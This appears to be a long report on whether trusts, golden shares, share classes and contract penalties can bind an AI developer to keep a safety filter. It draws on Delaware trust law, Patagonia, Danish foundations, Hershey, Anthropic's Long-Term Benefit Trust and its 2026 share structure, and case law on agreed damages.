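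The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, approved in August 2025, settled much of the enforcer's role. An enforcer now owes fiduciary duties unless the deed provides otherwise. Someone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond the general public's can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the deed removes that right. The deed can also give the enforcer exclusive standing, the right to bring a claim. Exclusive standing keeps out nuisance suits, but if the company wins a sole enforcer over to its side, nobody else can sue. The example company's deed should name two unconnected enforcers and let either sue alone.

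The trust can last indefinitely because the Delaware Code's *Rule against perpetuities* (2012) removes every limit on how long a purpose trust may hold personal property, which includes shares. The Uniform Trust Code, a model for many other states, allows such trusts only 21 years. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts*, a person who receives proper written notice of an irrevocable trust has 120 days to contest its creation. The trustees could start that period for the company and its stockholders by notifying them on the first day, although a challenge to the veto itself would remain possible after the period ended.

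The deed specifies who chooses the trustees, and it should also specify how they vote. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) explains that three or more trustees act by majority unless the deed provides otherwise. Under that default, two of three trustees could sign to release the filter.

Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, the Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for breach of trust, unfitness, or hostility that threatens the trust's efficient administration. The trustor, among others, can ask the court to do this. If the example company were the trustor, it could sue to remove a trustee who kept refusing consent, though it would struggle to show that following the deed made the trustee unfit. The deed can narrow the grounds for removal, but it cannot protect a trustee guilty of wilful misconduct.

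### Ways to change the trust

| Method | Who must agree, if the deed is silent | What the deed should provide |
|---|---|---|
| A power reserved in the deed | Nobody has this power unless the deed grants it | No such power for the company or its appointees |
| Consent under section 3342 | The trustor, all serving trustees and other fiduciaries, and all serving enforcers | No changes by consent |
| Out-of-court settlement under section 3338 | Everyone whose interest the settlement affects | No settlement may change the trust's terms |
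| Merger with another trust | The trustees | No mergers |
| Transfer of assets to a new trust | The trustees, if they have power to pay out the assets | No power to pay out or transfer the share |
| Court modification | The Court of Chancery, if the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose | A successor purpose |

A company determined to change the trust would first seek consent. Section 3342 lets the trustor, trustees and enforcers together rewrite an irrevocable trust, even against its material purpose, and the rule that otherwise protects a trust's purpose expressly exempts such changes. If the company were the trustor, it would only have to persuade the others, as it would with any agreed release. It might also wait until an enforcer's position was vacant, because the statute requires consent only from enforcers "then serving". An out-of-court settlement normally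 may not violate a material purpose, but it can if the trustor signs.

The title of section 3342 refers to a living trustor, but the text doesn't explain how that applies to a company. If a company counts as a living trustor, its power to consent to changes could last as long as the company does, and a merger would probably pass that power to the buyer. An independent trustor would avoid this problem. For instance, a retired judge could set up the trust with donated money, and the trustees could use some of it to buy the golden share. The deed should still rule out changes by consent, as the section expressly permits. Trustees are not liable for refusing a change unless they commit wilful misconduct.

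Trustees might also be able to weaken a trust by merging it with another, a risk that is easier to overlook. They can do this without anyone's consent if the merger doesn't materially change a beneficiary's interest in the income or principal. A trust without beneficiaries has no such interests, so this limit doesn't restrict its trustees. Since July 2026, trustees have also been able to choose which trust's deed governs after the merger, so the original trust can keep its accounts and adopt new terms. The general rule against altering a purpose should stop them from abandoning the filter, but they might be able to drop an enforcer or a ban on payments.

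Decanting, or transferring a trust's assets to a new trust, is a smaller threat. The trustee must already have the power to pay out trust assets, and Fox Rothschild reports a case in which Chancery gave a transfer no effect because the trustee lacked that power. A trust set up only to keep a share doesn't need to give its trustee that power.

The company might also get rid of the trust without changing its deed. If the deed allows a sale of the share with a named person's consent, Chancery can approve a sale when that person unreasonably refuses, but it cannot do so if the deed prohibits any sale. Trustees may also be able to wind up a trust whose running costs would defeat its purpose, unless the deed forbids it. A share with no dividends provides no income, so the trust needs money of its own. If testing, staff and lawyers cost $2 million a year and investments return 4%, it needs about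 $50 million.

A trust deed cannot stop the legislature from changing trust law. The 2025 and 2026 changes both apply to trusts "whenever created", so an old deed can become amendable in new ways. A careful drafter would also exclude later statutes of the same kind, though the courts might not respect the exclusion.

### Patagonia and the European veto share

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has used a purpose trust since 2022. Its owners, the Chouinard family, put all the voting stock, about 2% of the shares, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. Fortune (2022) reports that the trust approves board appointments and charter changes. The other 98% of the shares, worth around $3 billion, went to a nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, which spends the dividends on environmental causes.

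Patagonia's ownership structure separates the votes from the money, so the trust doesn't profit by weakening the company's principles. An independent "Protector" can enforce the trust's purpose, and the company argues that the trust has no financial reason to abandon that purpose because its stock can never be sold, as Fast Company Middle East reports. But the family elects and oversees the trust's leadership, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. A 2022 Fortune article criticized the family for giving away the profits but keeping control. The trust may protect the company well against outsiders, but it offers much less protection if the family changes its mind. For the same reason, an AI developer's founders should not choose the trustees meant to restrain them.

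Some European companies use a narrower arrangement, which its supporters call steward-ownership. People active in the business hold nearly all the votes, and an outside foundation holds a share with about 1% of the votes and a veto over selling the company or changing the ownership rules. The Purpose Foundation, based in Switzerland, holds such a share in Ecosia, a search engine company in Berlin. It holds vetoes at several companies and would damage its standing with all of them if it sold its consent at one, so it has more to lose than a holder with a single veto. Its job is also easier than the filter holder's would be, because the sale of a company is easy to notice.

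### Danish foundations

Denmark has many industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that have no owners and control businesses such as Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. A state agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them and can remove unfit board members. A private purpose trust in Delaware has no such public supervisor. A Danish foundation also needs official permission to change its charter, but it can still get it. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation obtained an amendment that let its stake in the brewer fall below half of the capital, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The brewer used that freedom to help pay for a large acquisition the following year.

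Foundation-owned companies seem to last. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared them with Danish companies under other kinds of ownership and found that they kept the same owner for longer, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of steward-ownership often quote a figure from Danish research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others.

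Founders tend to give foundations businesses that have already succeeded, so the gap does not show that foundations cause survival. Suppose that of every 100 new companies, 20 last 25 years and 10 last 40. If founders transferred only 25-year-old companies to foundations, half of those would reach 40 even if the foundations made no difference, compared with 10% of all new companies. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of the same age and size, but they cannot easily measure a founder's reasons for choosing a foundation. Also, if a study counts acquired companies as not surviving, a foundation can improve its companies' survival rate just by refusing to sell.

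An owner that refuses to sell is useful for protecting the filter, whatever its effect on profits. But the survival figures measure only whether the company stayed in business, and a company could last a century after dropping its safeguards.

### The Hershey sale

The Hershey Trust shows how honest trustees can decide to sell. The chocolate company's founder, Milton Hershey, left his controlling stake to a charitable trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes, and more than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock. That July the trustees announced that they were exploring a sale, and Wrigley later offered about $12.5 billion.

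Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale because it would harm the community. The court issued an injunction in early September, and an appeals court upheld it. By then the trustees had already voted 10 to 7 to reject the offers.

The trustees had a respectable case for selling, since their purpose was to support the school and the shares were a means of paying for it. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used movements in Hershey's share price to estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in stockholder wealth. They thought the intervention had harmed the children it was supposed to protect.

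The trustees of a trust to "prevent unlawful seizures of power" would face the same temptation. They could accept $1 billion to allow the filter's removal, spend it on training election officials, and argue that this served the trust's purpose better. If the trust's purpose were to keep this filter, the payment would do nothing to serve it. That narrower purpose is less appealing as a statement of values, but it makes the veto much harder to sell.

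### Objections to the trust

The company may capture the trustees without bribing them, because it controls most of what they know about its models and can offer them later jobs and research grants. Danish evidence supports keeping trustees and managers apart. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's managers. A deed can forbid payments to trustees and their employers during the trustees' terms and for five years afterwards. It can also give the trustees a budget for independent tests, but it can't stop them from gradually adopting the company's view of the risks.

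The trust is meant to give the veto some insulation from outside pressure, but trustees who choose their own successors may become too insular. Hershey's trustees accepted ten-year term limits in 2016 after another dispute with the attorney general. An outside body could appoint the trustees instead, but then the company would know whom to influence. If a university appointed all of them, for example, the company might win its favor by funding a new laboratory. Fixed terms, with several unrelated bodies each filling one seat, seem a reasonable compromise.

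A third worry is that the trustees won't understand the technology. They need less expertise than directors, since they don't run the company and the Filter Test gives a result they can read. But they will still have to judge hard cases, such as whether a new kind of model needs a different test. They can hire advisers for that, provided the company doesn't choose or pay the advisers.

The objection about mistakes is harder to answer. If the filter becomes harmful, Chancery cannot change the trust's purpose merely because that purpose has become unwise. The deed must therefore state when the trustees may release the company, and perhaps end the trust after a fixed period. The company could argue over each of these terms, but that seems acceptable if the people deciding gain nothing by agreeing with it.

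### The example company's trust

The example company could issue its golden share to three trustees whose deed includes these terms:

> The trustees hold the Safety Share only to keep the Filter Test in force, and may not sell it. They may consent to a release or transfer of a model that fails the test only if all three find that the test no longer reduces the risk of an unlawful seizure of power, or that a replacement would reduce it more. They must publish their reasons 60 days before consent takes effect, and either enforcer may sue during that time. Nobody may give the trust, a trustee, an enforcer or anyone connected with them anything in return for consent. Nobody may change this deed by consent, settlement, merger or transfer to another trust.

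The trust makes the veto holder more reliable, because even a determined board cannot replace, outvote or defund the holder. The trust does not extend what the veto covers, so the board's best options are the ones it had before, such as disputing the test's result or finding a gap in the company's charter.

A buyer of the company cannot buy the trust's share, and if the company is not the trustor, the buyer gains no power over the trust deed. A merger or a sale of the model alone is still as much of a threat as before. If the company becomes insolvent, its creditors cannot seize the share because the trust owns it, but this helps little because they want the model.

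The trust's biggest improvement over the earlier drafts comes when the company seeks an agreed release. A trustee who sold consent would breach a duty of loyalty, and a company that knowingly paid for it could be liable too. An enforcer would have 60 days to ask the Court of Chancery to stop the release before any customer received the unfiltered model. But the company can still try to persuade all three trustees that the filter is obsolete, and with $2 billion at stake it can afford a lot of research on the question.

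## How firmly does Anthropic's trust bind the company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that chooses most of the company's directors. If the board drops a safeguard, the trustees cannot veto the decision and can only replace the directors who made it. The founders and employees can overrule the trustees by voting together.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

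The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic added to its charter when it closed a funding round. The stock lets the trust elect and remove some directors. The number grew in stages, depending on the date and how much money Anthropic had raised, and by November 2024 the trust had the right to choose three of five directors. The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, and they can ask for information they reasonably need. The notice gives them time to object, but the company can act without their consent.

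The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances this purpose against its stockholders' interests. The purpose is so broad that a trustee could accept the removal of a filter in good faith, much as Hershey's trustees could consider selling the chocolate company.

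John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders that have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. A lax trustee is therefore unlikely to be sued, because the only possible plaintiffs are the company the trustee is supposed to watch and the investors who profit from it.

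### Three ways to change the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could agree with the board or the stockholders to change the trust. A provision Anthropic called a failsafe also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected to the failsafe. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or said who held the votes, so he argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could ever do something stockholders disliked.

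He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that a charter amendment modifying the trust needed the support of at least 75% of the board and a stockholder vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, stockholders could meet the threshold before November 2025 with either 75% of the voting power (not counting Class T or non-voting preferred stock) or separate majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The second option made "supermajority" slightly misleading, since the founders and the main investors might have agreed on a change that many other stockholders opposed.

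The 75% board vote was the better protection. On a board of five, 75% requires four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to support the amendment. The trustees could also have removed a director who seemed likely to support it.

The trust agreement also matters, because it determines how the trustees choose their successors and how anyone can change the trust. Unlike the charter, it is private, and Anthropic did not publish it. If stockholders could use the agreement to replace the trustees, they would not need to amend the charter.

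### The five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public offering on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the company offered to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
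| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with The New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. The family owns part of the newspaper, while Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company and so lose no money if they put safety ahead of profit.

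The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore control it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote. The founders may also vote their Class A shares as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total.

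The founders can use the Class F share to elect all the directors except the trust's, and to defeat any proposal that public investors put to a general vote.

### Who can overrule the trustees now?

The founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, according to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus. Employees vote through Class E stock, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, as Libnanews notes, so the founders apparently cannot abolish the trust's rights with their 50.1% alone.

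Public investors are much less of a threat to the trust than they would be at an ordinary company. In 2023, the danger seemed to be that large investors would gather enough votes to remove the trust if it was costing them money. Google and Amazon now hold non-voting Class N stock, and no buyer of Class A shares can outvote the founders. But insiders now hold the power to overrule the trust, and they include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

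The board may still block the founders and employees, because it has to propose any charter amendment and the trust elects most of its members. But a charter can provide in advance that a share's rights end after a particular vote or event, in which case no amendment is needed. Anyone relying on the trust should therefore check how its rights can lapse as well as how the charter can be amended.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T stock. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passes to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those would probably not stop them from dropping a filter.

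### When the founders leave

According to Libnanews, the founders' control would end about a year and a half after five of the seven had left. Fewer than three eligible founders must remain for 90 days in a row, and Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the share sooner.

The employees' Class E stock expires at the same time, according to thezvi, who expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Class A holders would elect the remaining directors and decide general matters. The trust is therefore likely to bind later managers more firmly than it binds the founders. This fits Elster's point that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others. It also means the trust is weakest in the years when the founders expect to build the most powerful systems.

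KSL reports that the board's members will also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, and it should help here too. A buyer who acquired every Class A share could replace only a minority of the board, and would need more than one annual election to do it.

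Staggered board terms could also weaken the trust. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, which means serious misconduct, not a disagreement about a filter. The trust would keep its power to remove directors at any time only if the charter overrode this rule.

### What the trust would have to do to save a filter

Suppose Anthropic had the example company's filter and its board had decided to remove it. To keep the filter, the trustees would have to succeed at each of these steps:

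1. They find out in time. Raising the threshold at which a filter blocks requests probably does not alter the company enough to require notice, and trustees can hardly ask for test results that they do not know exist.
2. They agree that the removal upsets the balance they have to protect, although the board will have reasons for thinking otherwise.
3. They ask the directors they elected to reverse the decision. These directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to follow the trustees' wishes.
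4. If the directors refuse, the trustees remove them and find qualified people who are willing to join the board in the middle of a dispute.
5. The new directors study the question for themselves and assemble a majority to restore the filter.
6. The board makes management carry out the order, and replaces the chief executive if he resists. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss him.

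If the trustees had a four-in-five chance of succeeding at each step, they would save the filter only about a quarter of the time. They would also have to finish before customers received the unfiltered model, and before the founders and employees could organise a vote to overrule them. A trust with a veto would still have to find out about the removal and might have to go to court. But it would not need to persuade or replace anyone, because the company could not lawfully act until the trustees consented.

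Anthropic's trust may have less control over the board than its majority of seats suggests. One of those seats, the seventh, is "trickier" than the others, according to thezvi. Filling it reportedly requires a committee's consent as well as the trust's choice. If the trust has four of the seven seats and cannot fill one of them alone, it fully controls only three. The consent requirement would matter most if managers sat on the committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, already sits on the committee that handles nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic can put her there because it is a controlled company and so exempt from Nasdaq's usual rule that such committees be independent.

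The sixth step has a discouraging precedent. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, as did the staff, many of whom held valuable equity. The company reinstated him five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Soon afterwards, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that unusual board structures are a weak defence against the profit motive.

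After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer has some merit, since Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' interests and a trust that acts by electing directors is less likely to act suddenly. But that slowness, though reassuring to investors, is a disadvantage if the trustees need to stop a release planned for the following week.

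### The trust's appointments

The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. Its first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. The trust had been entitled to choose a majority of the board since November 2024, but its appointees did not form one until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

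After Kreps left in May 2026, the board had six directors, of whom the trust had apparently chosen three. Outsiders have struggled to establish which directors count as the trust's, and some suspected that Anthropic included its own president, Daniela Amodei, among them. If so, the number of directors attributed to the trust would be weak evidence of its independence.

The trust also lost two trustees early on. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, stepped down within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, the only AI alignment researcher among the first five, left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust did not fill either place until the following year. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, is the current chair. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the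 Federal Reserve.

These are accomplished people, and the trust's slowness may reflect care in choosing directors. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee gives a similar impression. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither specializes in AI, so they will depend heavily on staff or outside advisers to tell them whether a filter still works.

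### The pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safety measures the company will have in place as its models become more capable. Since 2023 the policy had included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

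Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer does little good if less careful rivals carry on. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic may well be right about the effects of a pause, but competition was the most foreseeable reason it would want to escape the pledge, and a promise that lapses when a rival catches up does not bind the company in that situation. The company has kept to this position since, and thezvi reads the prospectus as making clear that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

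The trustees could comment on the change but not block it, because the earlier policy let the board approve amendments "in consultation with" the trust. They do not appear to have published their advice, and they did not remove any director over the new policy. Their appointees did not yet make up a majority of the board, although the trust had been entitled to a majority for fifteen months.

This episode is weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because the trustees may have agreed with Kaplan. Still, a trust with a veto over the pledge would have had to consent or refuse, and the public would have learned its decision. Because the trustees only advised, outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the change, opposed it or hardly discussed it.

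### Is the failsafe a mistake?

The designers had good reasons to include a failsafe. The trust was an experiment, and its trustees choose their own successors and don't answer to voters. If the trustees proved incompetent or fell under the influence of a rival company, Anthropic would need a way to correct the problem. A very large majority of stockholders might seem unlikely to agree to use the failsafe unless something had gone badly wrong.

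That reasoning works better for some disputes than for others. If the trustees chose an incompetent board, stockholders who differed on much else might unite against them, and would be right to. But a high threshold helps little when the trust is protecting a safeguard that costs every stockholder money. Stein-Perlman was right to ask who holds the votes, though his word "powerless" is probably too strong, since overruling the trust would take time and attract publicity.

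Whether the company keeps its safeguards now depends mainly on the founders and employees, to whom the filing gives a special role. It describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders understand the technology much better than ordinary investors do, and they left OpenAI partly over safety. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The $2 billion from removing the filter would be about 0.13% of the $1.5 trillion valuation the company expects, so the founders would probably not risk their reputations for it.

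Even people who have given most of their money away might find a larger temptation harder to resist. Employees who have pledged shares to charity still want those shares to rise, because the charities would have more to spend. The founders also have a motive unrelated to their personal wealth. They believe the world is safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier, and that belief could justify removing almost any safeguard that slowed the company down.

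Anthropic could strengthen the trust without giving it control of daily business. It could add one term to the Class T stock requiring the trustees' consent before the company releases a model that failed a named test. This would be a small legal change, because the trustees already hold a share under the charter and have no financial stake. The practical effect would be larger, because the trustees would become responsible for decisions about particular products and would need their own technical staff.

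The failsafe could also be narrower. The founders and employees could keep the power to replace trustees who were unfit or had conflicts of interest, but only after publishing their reasons and waiting a year. During that year, the outgoing trustees would keep their veto over safeguards. That would let the company correct a bad trust, but would make the failsafe too slow for anyone who wanted to remove a filter quickly.

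## Can a contract make removal too expensive?

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who drop a safeguard, but they cannot make the company pay for dropping it. A contract might deter removal if it made dropping the safeguard cost the example company more than the $2 billion it stands to gain. But American courts usually refuse to enforce a payment designed to make a breach too expensive.

### Agreed damages and penalties

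Parties to a contract often agree in advance what one of them will pay for breaking a promise, because proving a loss later is slow and uncertain. Section 356 of the Restatement, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, allows this only if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large amount is a penalty, and the injured party can then recover only its actual loss. The Washington Court of Appeals (1989) traced the rule to the principle that damages should compensate, not punish.

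A large sum is not necessarily a penalty. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a fee of up to $550 million that Bell Atlantic had agreed to pay if its merger with NYNEX fell through under certain conditions. The loss would have been hard to measure, and the fee was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value.

The filter contract has a different problem because nearly all the harm falls on people who did not sign it. Since the safety body's $10 million loss is hard to prove, a court might accept an agreed sum of $20 million or $30 million, but it is very unlikely to accept $2 billion. The $50 billion of expected harm to the public doesn't count, because it isn't the safety body's loss. The rule therefore limits what the company pays for a breach to an amount it can easily afford.

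### The English test

English courts used to ask much the same question, whether the sum was a "genuine pre-estimate of loss". The UK Supreme Court changed the test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a dispute over the sale of an advertising group. Makdessi had sold control of the group to Cavendish and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, breaking that promise cost him the remaining instalments of the price and let Cavendish buy his other shares cheaply.

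The court upheld both terms. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015) explains that, under the court's new test, a clause is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) quotes a "strong initial presumption" that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. In *An Examination of Judicial Reasoning* (2018), the law professor Larry DiMatteo called the decision an assault on the penalty rule, since the clauses would have failed the traditional criteria.

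This test suits the safety body better. The body exists to keep the filter in place, so its legitimate interest is plainly larger than the donations it would lose. But *Cavendish* was about protecting a business's goodwill, and its companion case was about an £85 parking charge. A judge might still think $2 billion is out of all proportion to a small charity's interest.

The example company could agree that English law governs the contract, but an American court might refuse to apply English law if the result conflicted with a basic policy of the state most closely connected with the contract. Choosing English law would be more useful if the safety body were English and the company had enough property in England to pay the sum.

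### Losing a benefit instead of paying a fine

Delaware allows something similar if the contract is structured differently. A company can promise to keep the filter and pay if it breaks that promise, or someone else can promise to pay the company on condition that the filter stays. In the second arrangement, removing the filter is not a breach, but the company doesn't earn the money.

The Delaware Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), an opinion on the Delaware Courts website. Partners who left Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, were due part of their money in four annual instalments, which they would lose if they competed with the firm. Six of them joined competitors, and the firm withheld between just under $100,000 and over $5 million from each. The Court of Chancery found the term to be an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Supreme Court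 reversed, reasoning that agreed damages are a remedy for breach, while the partners had only failed to meet a condition for payment.

Cantor Fitzgerald was a limited partnership, and the court relied partly on a statute that lets partnership agreements impose penalties and forfeitures. Later in 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court extended the reasoning to ordinary companies in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*. Rutledge managed a car-parts plant on a salary of $109,000. When he left for a competitor, his employer demanded the proceeds of stock it had given him over several years. The judges held that courts should not review such terms for reasonableness, even when the terms require someone to return money already received. They left open a possible exception for an extreme case in which a long and ruinous clawback deprived an unsophisticated person of any real choice. According to FindLaw,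 the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling then applied it. Ogletree Deakins notes that the trial court still had to decide whether Rutledge had broken the terms.

A developer with good lawyers is a sophisticated party, so the example company could probably use the same device. But both rulings concerned people who left to compete, and a court might treat a company that is still in business differently. The Delaware Supreme Court also said in *Thompson Street Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Sonova United States Hearing Instruments* (2025) that a court may excuse a failed condition if the condition was not a material part of the bargain and enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss. The contract should therefore state that keeping the filter is a main reason for the payment.

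Suppose an investor takes shares in the example company now but owes part of the price later, and only if the model has passed every Filter Test up to then. The company must produce the passes to get its money, so the investor doesn't have to discover a secret breach. The deterrent therefore doesn't need to be the $8 billion that a one-in-four chance of discovery and collection would require. But at a discount rate of 10%, a payment due in ten years would have to be about $5.2 billion to be worth $2 billion today. Annual instalments would instead weaken the deterrent over time, because the amount at risk shrinks with each one. A board could remove the filter just after receiving the next-to-last instalment and lose only the last one.

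A clawback avoids both problems. The investor pays $2.1 billion at once, and the company must return it if the model ever fails the test. However, the investor then has to discover the failure and recover the money, so the company's chance of removing the safeguard without repaying matters again.

Putting the directors' own pay at risk, as in *LKQ*, would be much cheaper. If the seven directors together own 1% of the company, their share of the $2 billion gain is $20 million, which is less than the $50 million of stock they would forfeit. This is a good way to discourage a board that acts for its own profit, but it does little in a buyout, because the buyer can compensate the directors for the $50 million and still keep nearly all of the gain. The company could also waive the forfeiture, unless the safety body has a right to object.

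*Cantor Fitzgerald* suggests a stronger design, in which the penalty depends on a statute instead of an argument about what counts as a condition. The court noted that Delaware's statute on limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible alternative to corporations, also allows agreements to impose penalties that an ordinary contract could not. The example company could move its model into an LLC and make the safety body the only other member. The LLC agreement would require the company to keep the filter. If the company broke that promise, it would have to forfeit its interest in the LLC or pay $3 billion. A court might still decide that so large a penalty violates public policy, and the two members could agree to amend the agreement.

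### Deposits, loans and prices

The company could also hand over the money in advance. An escrow agent would hold $2.1 billion and return it after ten years if the filter was still in place. If the company could earn 10% on that money in its business and the deposit paid 4%, the arrangement would cost it $126 million a year.

Paying first does not in itself avoid the penalty rule. According to the study guide *Sales and Leases Outline*, a term in a sale of goods that lets one side keep a deposit counts as agreed damages and is void if the amount is unreasonably large. Paying first would still help in practice, because the company would have to sue to get its money back, while the safety body would not have to collect anything. The terms for releasing the money need care. In the *Thompson Street* case, an escrow agent held $7.75 million to cover claims after a merger and could pay it out on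 the joint instruction of both sides or after a final judgment. Joint instructions are normal in business, but in a safeguard agreement they would let the company and the safety body cancel the promise with one letter.

Loans raise fewer doubts about validity, because lenders commonly restrict what a borrower may do and a court is unlikely to think the board has signed away its powers. A loan covenant could make the whole debt fall due if the model failed the Filter Test. This is not normally a penalty, since the company only has to repay what it borrowed, but for the same reason breaking the covenant may not cost the company much. Suppose it owes $10 billion for another five years and would have to pay 3 percentage points more for a new loan. The extra interest would be $1.5 billion, which is less than the gain from removing the filter. The debt would have to exceed $13 billion to make removal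 unprofitable, though a smaller debt could be enough if nobody would lend to the company at all.

Lenders also can't be relied on to protect a filter. The holders of a majority of the debt can usually waive a covenant, and they may be glad to, because a borrower that has just gained $2 billion is more likely to repay them.

A milder version ties a loan's interest rate to the safeguard. The Italian power company Enel has sold bonds whose interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point if the company misses an environmental target, and it missed one in 2023. On $10 billion of debt, the same increase would cost the example company $25 million a year. The rate would have to rise by more than 4 percentage points to outweigh the $2 billion over five years.

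Customers could apply the same pressure by paying more for a filtered model. The UK Supreme Court treated one of the clauses in *Cavendish* as an adjustment of the price, which the penalty rule does not cover. American courts also let parties set different prices for different performance, though they may still apply the penalty rule if one of the prices is obviously a punishment. Customers would together have to pay at least an extra $400 million a year to protect the filter for five years, and most of them gain nothing from a filter against coups.

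### Court orders and named beneficiaries

The safety body could avoid having to set a price by seeking a court order. An order for specific performance would require the company to do what the contract promises, and an injunction could forbid the company to break it. American courts grant these orders when money would be an inadequate remedy. The safety body's small financial loss defeats its claim for damages but helps it here, because $10 million would not replace what the promise was meant to protect.

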